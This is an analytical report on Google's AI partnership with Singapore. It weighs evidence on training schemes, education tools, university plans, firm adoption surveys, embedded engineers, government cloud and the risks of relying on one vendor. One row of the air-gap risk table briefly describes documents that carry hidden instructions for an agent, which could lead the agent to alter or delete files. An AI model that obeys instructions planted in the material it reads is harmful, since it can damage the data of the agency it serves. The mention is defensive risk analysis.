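*Expanding our AI investments in Singapore* (King, 2026) gives a total of 28,000 that combines online learners and trainees. Google doesn't appear to have published the split, but older figures allow a rough estimate. *An expanded skills program to empower Singaporeans* (King, 2021) described an original target of 3,000 people, of whom 2,400 would train only online. By August 2022 the total was just over 5,500, and Google announced a longer traineeship with 60 places. If later cohorts were about that size, trainees would make up a few hundred of the 22,500 people who have joined since, so nearly all the growth probably came from online courses.

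It's also unclear what someone has to do to count as "trained". On 23 August 2022, Google put the total at over 5,500, while Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Skills Ignition SG Career Fair*, put it at more than 5,200. The two may have used different cut-off dates, or one may have included people who hadn't finished. Whether such people are counted matters much more for online courses than for the traineeship, because people can easily start a free trial and never come back. A completion rate would settle this, but none seems to be available.

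The 28,000 figure was already in Google's February announcement, three months before the partnership, and the May release repeats it unchanged.

### Jobs and pay

The only job figure comes from Google's August 2022 post, *Making digital training more accessible for Singaporeans*. Google surveyed the previous cohort of trainees and found that three out of four had a new job within six months of graduating. The post doesn't give the number of respondents, the kinds of jobs they found or their pay.

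Missing answers could change the result a good deal, because people who have found work are usually more willing to reply. Suppose a cohort had 100 trainees, 60 answered the survey and 45 of those had found work, which gives a rate of 75%. If only half of the 40 who didn't answer had found work, the true rate would be 65%.

State training schemes provide a rough comparison. Singapore's Ministry of Education's *Employment Outcome of Individuals Attending SkillsFuture Singapore Training Programmes* (2024) reports that more than 60% of participants in the pandemic schemes found new jobs within six months. The figure for the scheme that replaced them was over 54%. Google's 75% is higher, but Google interviews its applicants and can pick those with the best prospects. The newer state scheme also accepts people who already have jobs and may be in no hurry to change them.

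None of these figures has a comparison group, which is the more basic problem. If 75 of 100 trainees found work but 60 of them would have found it anyway, the programme helped 15 people find work. Even if all 75 would have found work anyway, the programme might have led some of them to better-paid jobs, but no wage data appear to be public, so nobody outside the programme can check.

Google also reported in 2021 that 90% of trainees felt they had gained the right skills for the digital economy. This figure measures satisfaction, and people who have just spent months on a well-known company's course may be confident about skills that no employer has yet tested.

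### The AI Challenge and the mass courses

The Skills Ignition SG AI Challenge is newer and much shorter. It is for final-year students, jobseekers and mid-career professionals in accountancy, human resources, law, and sales and marketing. According to Google's *Skills Ignition AI Challenge 2026*, participants commit to ten hours a week and attend compulsory online training in May, where they learn to automate tasks with Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents. They then submit a proposal for a real business problem. The best 50 get three mentoring sessions in June and present their work in July for a top prize of S$5,000.

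Google planned for 500 participants and had taken on 600, along with 27 organisations, by the 20 May release. The first training sessions were held that same month, so few of the 600 could have finished anything by then. The number who submitted a proposal doesn't appear to be public, nor does the number of organisations that used one.

The 27 organisations could still be the most useful part of the scheme, because a firm that adopts a participant's workflow has judged it worth having. Google would only need to ask each organisation six months later whether anyone there still uses the workflow.

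Some of the course material overstates what the tools can do. The human resources track describes a handbook made with NotebookLM as "100% compliant", but no language model can guarantee that. A participant who learned to trust the handbook without checking it against employment law would be worse at the job than before the course. The training also covers only Google's products, and each participant gets a three-month trial of a paid Gemini plan. That is a reasonable exchange for free training, but it gives Google a commercial interest in how many people it trains.

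Both schemes belong to Majulah AI, Google's name for its training work in Singapore ("majulah" is Malay for "onward"). Gemini Academy is the broadest part, with courses for everyone, including older people. Google gives no participant count for it. According to King's February post, Google has helped nearly 350,000 Singaporeans learn digital skills since 2020, across all its programmes. A total that large presumably includes some very short courses.

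Majulah AI has one target with a date, which is to give 50,000 students and educators AI skills by 2027. Google and the Ministry of Education, which share this aim, are setting up AI Living Labs at colleges, starting with ITE College East and Nanyang Polytechnic. According to Google, students in the labs work on problems that local companies supply. This could be good practice for a first job. But unless the ministry defines what counts as a skill, the partners could meet the target just as easily by counting 50,000 people who each attended one talk.

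### AI tools for teachers

Google has switched on AI tools in Workspace for Education, its package of email, documents and classroom software, for all teachers from primary school to junior college. Google DeepMind calls the tools Gemini for Education. Teachers can use them to plan lessons and adapt material, such as by turning one reading passage into an easier and a harder version. According to the joint release, this gives teachers more time for teaching and mentoring, but the release gives no figures for time saved or for how many teachers use the tools.

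A trial in England suggests the claim is plausible. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024) reports on the trial, which involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. Those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time on planning than those who didn't use such tools, a saving of about 25 minutes a week. An independent panel found no noticeable difference in the quality of the materials.

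Saving 25 minutes a week is helpful but modest. Today's models could probably save more, since they are much better than those of 2024. But the teachers in England had volunteered, while Singapore has given the tools to everyone, including people who don't want to use them. The trial also didn't show that pupils learned more. Teachers might spend the time they save helping struggling children or doing other paperwork.

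The ministry's AI courses for teachers will range from basic AI literacy to lesson design and marking (Ng, 2026, *MOE to provide teachers with more support on using AI*). All primary, secondary and junior college teachers must complete three modules by 2027, the first of them by the end of 2026 (Tushara, 2026, *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules*). Google DeepMind promised in May to train teachers on its tools, but press accounts describe the compulsory modules as the ministry's plan, and it's unclear whether Google has any part in them. Because the modules are compulsory, the completion rate should be close to 100% whether or not teachers find them useful.

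Yap (2026) reports in *Chinese Language teachers in secondary schools to use AI for marking essays* that these teachers could do so from September. Teachers still review and refine the AI's comments, which is a sensible safeguard. But it has the same weakness as human approval in the agents trial: a teacher with 40 essays left to check may start to accept whatever the AI has written.

### The ministry's rules for pupils

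Schools introduce AI to pupils in stages. The table combines information from *AI usage in schools* (2026), a reply by Singapore's Ministry of Education to members of parliament, and Shuqun Primary School's *Parents guide on AI and your child*. The ages are approximate.

| Level | Ages | What pupils may do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Primary 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 | Learn what AI is; schools set no work that requires using it |
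| Primary 4 to 6 | 10 to 12 | Use tools designed for education, in school and under a teacher's supervision |
| Secondary | 13 to 16 | Use AI more independently; where a task allows it, students must say where they used it |
| Pre-university | 17 to 18 | Use AI as a collaborator, with continued emphasis on safety and ethics |

The ministry chose Primary 4 because by then most children can read, write and do basic arithmetic, and have begun to plan their work and judge their own thinking. The youngest children might also mistake a chatbot for a person, according to the parents' guide.

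Primary pupils use AI tools in the Student Learning Space, the ministry's online platform, rather than Gemini itself. In an English lesson, for example, ten-year-olds can draft a composition and ask the platform's Learning Assistant how to show a character's fear through actions. The assistant comments on each draft and redirects pupils to the topic if they stray from it or ask for the answer. A teacher has to activate it and can cap the number of exchanges, according to *Schools introduce AI in approach that is age- and development-appropriate* (2026) by Singapore's Ministry of Education.

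The ministry anonymises data from its own tools and doesn't let outside companies train their models on it. Schools that use commercial products must check that the data they enter contains no personal information. Eileen Chong, an MP, asked whether parents must give consent before their children use such products. In its reply, the ministry explained how schools keep parents informed but didn't mention consent.

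These rules are cautious compared with those in some other countries. The ministry says China, the United Arab Emirates and Britain have introduced AI from the first year of primary school. In a September letter to The Straits Times' *Forum* (2026), it added that teachers may deliberately withhold AI so that pupils struggle productively with a problem. National exams also ban AI, except in some supervised coursework, so pupils who rely on it all year will probably do badly in them.

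It is harder to say whether the stages are right. The ministry told parliament that it funds research on the subject, including a long-term study of children by A*STAR that will start collecting data on AI use in 2027. Chong asked when the findings would come out, but the ministry gave no date in its reply. A study that follows children can show that heavy users of AI do worse at school, but it will have trouble showing why. AI might have weakened their skills, or children who were already struggling might have turned to it for help. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, because chance would decide which children used the AI.

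### The agreement with Nanyang Technological University

University students get direct access to Google's tools. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) signed a separate memorandum with Google on 30 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *NTU Singapore, Google deepen AI collaboration* (2026), the two will "explore" work on AI across the campus, models for the region's languages, scientific research and AI safety. The agreement also expands training and access to Google's tools to support NTU's aim of embedding AI in 40% of undergraduate courses by 2030.

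NTU Singapore's *Empowering students to thrive in the age of AI* (2026) announced that aim in April, promising that from August every undergraduate would have Gemini Enterprise, two of Google's tools for building AI applications, and computing credits. The October memorandum thus supports a plan already under way, much as the May partnership supported Google's February programme.

NTU starts from 5%, excluding computing and AI degrees. A typical student takes about 40 courses, so if the university spread AI evenly, the number of those courses with AI would rise from two to 16. In eight of them, students would have AI tutors, including some that lecturers build from their own course materials. In the other eight, students would build and manage AI agents to solve practical problems. For example, an engineering student might have agents produce several designs for a car and simulate how much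 energy each would use.

The tutors and the courses about agents need different evidence. The main test of the tutors is how students do in exams they sit without AI, since a student could let the tutor do the thinking. In the courses about agents, students are there to learn to work with AI. These courses seem likely to be useful, given how much professional work agents already do, but an employer would want to see that graduates can both run an agent and spot its mistakes. NTU plans to teach this in a compulsory course on responsible use.

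The 40% target doesn't measure any of that. A course could presumably count towards it even if nobody opens its optional tutor. NTU also says graduates can keep the agents they build and improve them at work. That would be useful, but agents built with Google's tools may be hard to move to another company's, so a graduate whose employer uses Microsoft might have to rebuild them.

### How to find out whether the programmes work

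The traineeship would be the easiest to test. If more applicants pass the interviews than there are places, Google and IMDA could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. Employers in Singapore pay monthly contributions into the retirement accounts of citizens and permanent residents, so the government could use those records instead of a survey to see who has a job and roughly what it pays. Google and IMDA should track both groups from the same date so that the comparison includes the losers' extra year in the job market.

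If 60% of the applicants who lost the lottery had work at the chosen date and the traineeship raised this to 75%, the study would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 60 trainees a year, it would have to combine three cohorts. A similar lottery for free online certificates could recruit thousands of people quickly, and would test the kind of training that most of the 28,000 probably had.

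Teachers already have Google's tools, so it's too late to compare those with access to those without. The ministry could still ask a randomly chosen half of all schools to take the second compulsory module early in 2027 and the rest to take it later that year, then compare how long teachers spend on planning and how independent teachers rate their lessons. This would cost very little, since every school has to do the module anyway.

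A trial of the Learning Assistant would have to be larger. Researchers usually report effects on test scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. To detect it, researchers would need nearly 400 pupils in each group if they could assign pupils one by one. But teachers use the assistant with whole classes, so researchers would have to assign whole classes, and classmates tend to have similar scores. If a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes, each group would need about 3,450 pupils, or 86 classes of 40. Adjusting for pupils' earlier results would reduce the number needed. Singapore has enough schools for such a trial. Pupils should sit the final test without AI.

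NTU has the best opportunity to run a trial because it can't convert hundreds of courses at once. It could choose at random which courses get tutors first and compare them with the courses still waiting. If the tutors lowered grades in unaided exams, the university would know by about 2028 and have time to change the plan before it reached 40%.

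## Adoption surveys, and Google's place in companies and government computing

In early 2026, a few months before the National AI Partnership, 28.5% of firms in Singapore told the Ministry of Manpower that they had adopted AI or were planning to. Google's main offer to companies under the partnership is its team of Forward Deployed Engineers, who build AI systems inside customers' organisations. Many of them will work from an engineering centre that opened in September. No measured results from their projects in Singapore appear to be public. Google has a longer record in government computing, which raises the question of how far Singapore should rely on one foreign supplier.

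### What the ministry's survey measures

The Ministry of Manpower surveyed 2,560 private establishments with 486,600 workers between January and March 2026, according to *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026). A footnote in the ministry's *Inaugural Release of Report on Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* limits "firms" to establishments with at least ten employees, so the survey leaves out the smallest shops and one-person businesses.

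The 28.5% covers very different levels of use:

| Stage | Share of all firms |
|---|---|
| AI integrated into business processes | 3.8% |
| Piloting or testing AI | 6.0% |
| Employees actively using AI | 11.3% |
| Planning to use AI | 7.4% |
| Not started | 71.5% |

The figure falls to 21.1% without the firms that were only planning to adopt AI. Fewer than one firm in 25 had made AI part of how the business runs, which is the stage the government most wants firms to reach.

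Adoption was highest in information and communications, at 74.1%, followed by professional services at 57.5% and finance and insurance at 56.4%. It was 21.9% in food and beverage services. Adoption varied about as much by firm size. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026) gives 76.4% for firms with more than 500 employees and 27.2% for those with fewer than 200. The national figure is close to the rate for the smaller firms because they are far more numerous.

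Other surveys give much higher figures because they count people rather than firms. CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026) covers a report by Google, the state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain, which found that about seven in ten of the working population use AI. IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* (2025) puts the share of workers who use AI tools at work at 73.8%. Both figures are compatible with the ministry's survey. If a town has 90 firms with 15 employees each and ten with 1,000 each, and only the ten large firms use AI, then 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ 88% of workers. Many people also use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

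Soon also puts Singapore behind China (47.5%) and Hong Kong (41.0%). This ranking means little, because the Chinese figure measures AI's "penetration" of industry and comes from a market research company, while the Singapore and Hong Kong figures come from different surveys of firms.

### Why the survey can't credit the partnership

The ministry finished its fieldwork in March, and Google and MDDI announced the partnership in May, so the survey can only serve as a baseline. Even a large rise in the next survey would be hard to attribute to the partnership, because adoption was already growing quickly. CNA's *Singapore's digital economy grows to S$144.1 billion as AI adoption accelerates* (2026) reports that nearly one in four businesses used AI in 2025, up from about one in seven a year earlier. Those figures come from IMDA, which may define adoption differently, but they suggest that the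 ministry's number would have risen without Google's help.

The government is also running other schemes, including a support package for firms that redesign jobs and six months of free premium AI tools for people who take certain courses. The ministry's published results have no breakdown by supplier. Its examples of tools that smaller firms give their staff are ChatGPT, DeepSeek and IBM Cognos Analytics, none of which Google makes.

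If the ministry had drawn its 2,560 establishments purely at random, two such surveys could differ by about 2.5 percentage points by chance alone. A few dozen projects by Google's engineers would be too few to produce a detectable change in the results.

A study with a comparison group comes closer to measuring AI's effect on a firm. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026) used online job advertisements to identify which firms were using AI and when they started. It matched these firms with similar ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if the adopters' revenue grew by 20% and the similar firms' revenue grew by 4%, the estimated effect of AI would be the difference of 16 percentage points.

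One year after firms adopted AI, their revenue was 16% higher and their employment 8% higher, according to NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026), which reproduces a press report on the study. But the firms had no statistically significant gain in productivity or profit within four years. Revenue can rise faster than employment without a gain in productivity if a firm also spends more on software and supplies.

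This seems to conflict with the Ministry of Manpower's survey, in which 70.7% of firms using AI said its main effect on their employees' work was higher productivity. Both can be right, because a manager may correctly notice that staff write reports faster while the firm earns no more from the time saved. Managers may also overestimate the benefit of a tool they chose to buy.

The trade ministry's data end in 2024, before most firms could use capable agents, so the study may understate what today's systems can do. Some firms may also have advertised for AI specialists because they were already planning to expand. Matching reduces this problem, but it can't account for plans that don't appear in the data.

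### How a Forward Deployed Engineer works

A Forward Deployed Engineer stays at a company to write the software, whereas a traditional consultant may leave it with a set of recommendations. Large technology firms copied the approach from the data-analysis company Palantir, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) reports that projects take between six weeks and six months, depending on complexity.

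The steps below combine Lee's description with a Google advertisement for similar jobs in the United States. The customer is an invented insurer.

1. The engineer learns how the insurer works, which rules it has to follow and where staff lose time. Together they choose a task, such as sorting claims for water damage.
2. The engineer builds a prototype that reads a claim and drafts a decision. Staff try it on old claims whose outcomes they already know.
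3. The engineer connects the prototype to the insurer's customer records, payment system and access controls, some of which may be decades old.
4. The engineer builds tests for accuracy, safety and speed, and tools that record what the system does. The insurer decides which claims a person must approve.
5. The system goes live. The insurer's own engineers, who have helped to build it, learn to run it.
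6. The engineer reports recurring problems to Google, which may turn the solutions into reusable software or new product features.

The third step addresses a problem that large firms report. In the Ministry of Manpower's survey, 56.1% of firms with more than 500 employees named integration with existing systems as a challenge, compared with 37.2% of those with fewer than 200. Almost equal shares of the two groups named high costs, but a large firm can spread the cost of an engineer over more claims or customers. The engineers therefore seem likely to help the firms that are already ahead, unless Google turns what they learn into something cheap enough for a firm with 20 employees.

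The last step is useful to Google but could be awkward for the insurer. A solution that took the insurer's staff months to work out might end up in a product that its competitors can buy. The contract should state what the engineer may take away.

The engineer also has a commercial role, since Google's advertisement puts the job in its "Go-To-Market team", which is roughly the sales side of the business. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced a US$750 million fund to help consulting firms and other partners sell AI agents, which also pays for embedded engineers. A Google engineer may give excellent advice about how to build an agent, but is unlikely to recommend a competitor's product or tell the customer that a spreadsheet would be enough.

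Companies in Singapore can hire this kind of help elsewhere. In June, The Straits Times found at least 35 openings for the role, at employers including Google, ByteDance, Singtel and Mistral AI, according to Lee. The software company Databricks already had about 30 such engineers in the country and planned to add more than 30. CNA's *NCS opens AI Mission Centre in Ang Mo Kio* (2026) reports that NCS, Singtel's technology services subsidiary, will triple its number of embedded AI engineers to over 300. Good engineers are expensive, though, with mid-career pay starting at around S$120,000 a year.

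### The engineering centre and its customers

Google officially opened its Singapore Engineering Center on 15 September 2026. It had hired more than 85 specialists for the first phase in under six months, according to Cheong's *Google ramps up hiring for its Singapore engineering centre* (2026). The centre is Google Cloud's first in Southeast Asia, according to Xinhua's *Google Cloud opens first Southeast Asia engineering center in Singapore* (2026), and its engineers work on AI, data, networking and storage as well as customer support.

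The 85 are therefore not all Forward Deployed Engineers, and Google doesn't appear to have published how many are. Google had announced the centre in February, before the partnership, and was then looking to fill more than 150 positions in Singapore, as Siew (2026) reported at the time in *Google grows R&D investments in Singapore, advances local AI efforts*. The joint release in May already referred to the centre's launch. The partnership added a promise that the expanded team would help Singapore-based companies.

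The centre shares a site with Google DeepMind's lab. EDB quotes Moe Abdula, a vice-president at Google Cloud, as saying this lets the company "transform research into ready-to-deploy products at rapid speed". This is plausible, since an engineer who finds that a model misunderstands Singaporean speech can talk in person to someone who works on the model.

The best-documented customer is Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and food delivery company. Drivers and passengers make more than 10 million voice calls a month through its app, and many don't share a language. Cheong describes a translation system that Google's engineers developed with Grab to handle dialects, accents and tone quickly enough for a natural conversation. In a second project, Google DeepMind's researchers and engineers helped adapt a weather model so that Grab can tell delivery riders when to set off and when to wait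 out the rain.

Both are sensible uses of AI, but Cheong's account gives no results for either. Grab could test the translation system fairly easily by turning it on for a random half of calls between people who speak different languages, then comparing cancelled trips and repeat calls with and without it. For the weather model, it could compare late orders and riders' accidents in districts with and without the new forecasts.

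Grab is also an unusual customer because it is a large technology company with many engineers. Success there wouldn't show that the same approach works for a shipping agent or a chain of clinics. In another example, Yap Wei Yih, a Google engineer in Singapore, told Lee about building safety guardrails for a commercial bank's AI products and customer service agents. Lee doesn't name the bank or say how well the guardrails worked.

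For start-ups, the May release names two programmes, AI Cloud Takeoff and Google for Startups Accelerator: AI First. It does not give the number of participants or how many survived, raised money or found customers.

An earlier scheme, AI Trailblazers, was specific about what participants would get. Siew (2023), in *Singapore sets up AI sandboxes with Google Cloud to boost adoption*, reports that up to 100 organisations would have 100 days of free access to Google Cloud's AI tools and computing power. After a one-day workshop with Google's engineers, each would build a prototype and try to turn it into a basic working product. The free period let organisations with little money experiment, and it also left whatever they built running on Google's cloud when the 100 days ended. The most useful figure would be the number of prototypes still in use.

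### The government's cloud and its AI cluster

Singapore's government agencies use commercial clouds through a common platform called Government on Commercial Cloud, which in 2023 offered services from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. By contrast, Siew's 2023 article reports that only Google had approval to provide AI services to agencies through the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster, which launched in May of that year.

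That gave Google an early lead in a fairly narrow area. Agencies could train applications on their own databases without exposing the data outside. At a demonstration in Google's office, GovTech executives said that Vica, the government's public chatbot, could now learn a new subject in two or three hours instead of 30 to 40, and answered about 90% of relevant questions. The AI only worked out what someone was asking, and agencies still wrote the answers in advance. This prevented it from inventing a policy, but if it misidentified the question, a citizen could get the answer to a different one.

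No public document appears to show whether Google is still the cluster's only supplier. Even if it is, agencies can now also get advanced AI outside the cluster. In August 2025, GovTech made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's search tools available on the ordinary government cloud, according to GovInsider. GovTech's own programmers also use Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's exclusivity in 2023 therefore seems to have covered only one environment, and it probably matters less now.

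The same month, Google agreed to provide Gemini on an air-gapped cloud to three agencies that handle sensitive work: GovTech, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), a technology agency under the Ministry of Defence. Selected public officers also got Google Agentspace, a separate product for searching across work applications and building agents. How the three agencies use the air-gapped version isn't public.

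### What an air gap protects against

Normally an agency sends a question to a model in Google's data centre and receives the answer over a network. With an air gap, the model runs in the agency's own data centre on machines that are cut off from the internet, so neither the question nor the answer leaves the building.

| Risk | Whether the air gap helps |
|---|---|
| A hacker attacks over the internet | Yes, because the machines can't be reached that way |
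| Google receives the agency's documents | Yes, unless someone carries them out, for example in a fault report |
| The US government orders Google to cut off service | Partly; the installed model should keep running, but updates could stop |
| Malicious software arrives in an update or on a USB drive | No |
| An employee misuses legitimate access | No |
| A document contains hidden instructions for an agent | Partly; the agent can't send files to an outsider, but could still alter or delete them |
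| The model gives a wrong answer | No |

The fourth and best-known risk is that files brought into an air-gapped system can carry malware. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which was isolated from the internet, and probably got in on a USB drive. An air-gapped AI system needs regular updates, so someone has to bring files in, and the agency has to check each one.

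Isolation also has drawbacks. An agent on an air-gapped network can't look up a new law or fill in a form on another agency's public website, which rules out much of what the agencies tested in the agents sandbox. The model also becomes outdated unless Google supplies new versions and staff install them. Models improve so fast that a year-old one may be much worse than what the public can use at home. These drawbacks are reasonable to accept for intelligence reports or police files, but excessive for drafting a notice about road works.

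### The worry about relying on Google

Few people seem to have published a full argument against Google's role in Singapore. Most criticism is narrower, such as Andre Low's question in parliament about foreign governments' access to citizens' data and the eGovAU blog's call for stronger contracts. Lim (2026), in *The tech chief betting on a ‘clear North Star’ and ‘deep care’*, observes that the partnerships are arguably as good for Google as for the government. That is a fair description of a commercial relationship, but Singapore therefore has reason to ask what happens if the two sides' interests diverge.

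Switching is the most ordinary problem. An agency that has built an application on Google's platform would have to rewrite the connections, repeat the safety tests, renew its security approvals and retrain its staff before it could move to another company's. Suppose this would cost S$1.5 million, and the agency pays Google S$1 million a year. If a rival offered the same service at the same price, Google could charge up to S$500,000 a year more for three years before moving became cheaper:

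Largest yearly increase = cost of switching / number of years

Google might not do this, since it wants a good reputation with other governments. But an agency with high switching costs has to rely on that restraint or on a contract that fixes the price.

Foreign law is harder to deal with by contract. Google Cloud can guarantee where data will stay, but under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can require an American provider to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Encryption helps if only the agency holds the keys, and an air gap helps more because Google doesn't have the data. Neither guarantees access to future models, as the July order barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models showed.

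A less obvious concern is Google's role in writing guidance. Google helped write the white paper on computer-use agents. This was planned from the start, as GovInsider reported in August 2025 that Google and the agencies would jointly issue recommendations. Google's role also predates the sandbox. According to Techgoondu (2022), the company was already involved in the national advisory council on the ethical use of AI when it signed the 2022 memorandum.

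A supplier knows things about its product that officials don't, and guidance written without the supplier's help could easily be impractical. With that help, though, the guidance may gradually come to fit what the supplier already sells. A recommendation might be safe and still require a feature that Google has and a smaller competitor would need a year to build. Nothing public suggests that Google has done this deliberately. The government could reduce the risk by letting suppliers give evidence but having officials and independent experts write the recommendations.

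### How far the alternatives reduce the risk

The government's best defence is that it already buys from several companies. Agencies have had three commercial clouds to choose from, and Singapore has signed agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. This gives officials bargaining power when they start a new project, but it helps less when a project already runs on Google's tools, because the application won't necessarily run on Microsoft's.

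Start-ups also seem to be using a mix of models. Darren Mowry, who heads Google Cloud's work with start-ups, said more founders now do this to balance cost and performance, Cher (2026) reports in *From tokens to outcomes*. Using several models doesn't require several cloud providers. Google's Vertex AI platform also lets customers test other companies' models and open-source ones, according to GovInsider. A start-up could quickly replace Gemini and still depend on Google for data storage, security settings and billing.

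Downloadable models offer more independence, because once an agency has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't switch it off or raise its price. But the agency has to maintain the system itself, and open models are generally some months behind the best private ones. That gap probably doesn't matter for sorting letters or summarising meetings, but it might matter for finding flaws in critical software before an attacker does.

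AI Singapore's SEA-LION models offer good performance in Southeast Asian languages, which foreign companies have less reason to provide. They are not a complete alternative to Google, though, because several versions are adapted from Gemma. Others are built on models by Meta or Alibaba. Google's charitable arm has also given US$1 million to AI Singapore's Project Aquarium, an open platform for data in the region's languages, as Tech Edition's *Google expands AI research and talent investment in Singapore* reports. Open data is worth funding because anyone can use it to train a competing model. If Google stopped releasing new versions of Gemma, AI Singapore could keep working with the old ones or build on another company's models.

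These alternatives make it unlikely that Google could force unfavourable terms on the whole government. The risk is greater for individual systems, particularly air-gapped ones, where a replacement would need new hardware and a long security review. An agency could find out how dependent it is by moving a copy of one important application to another supplier each year, using artificial data, and recording how long the move takes and what stops working. The agency could negotiate with some confidence if the move took three weeks, and it should know before renewing the contract if the move would take a year.
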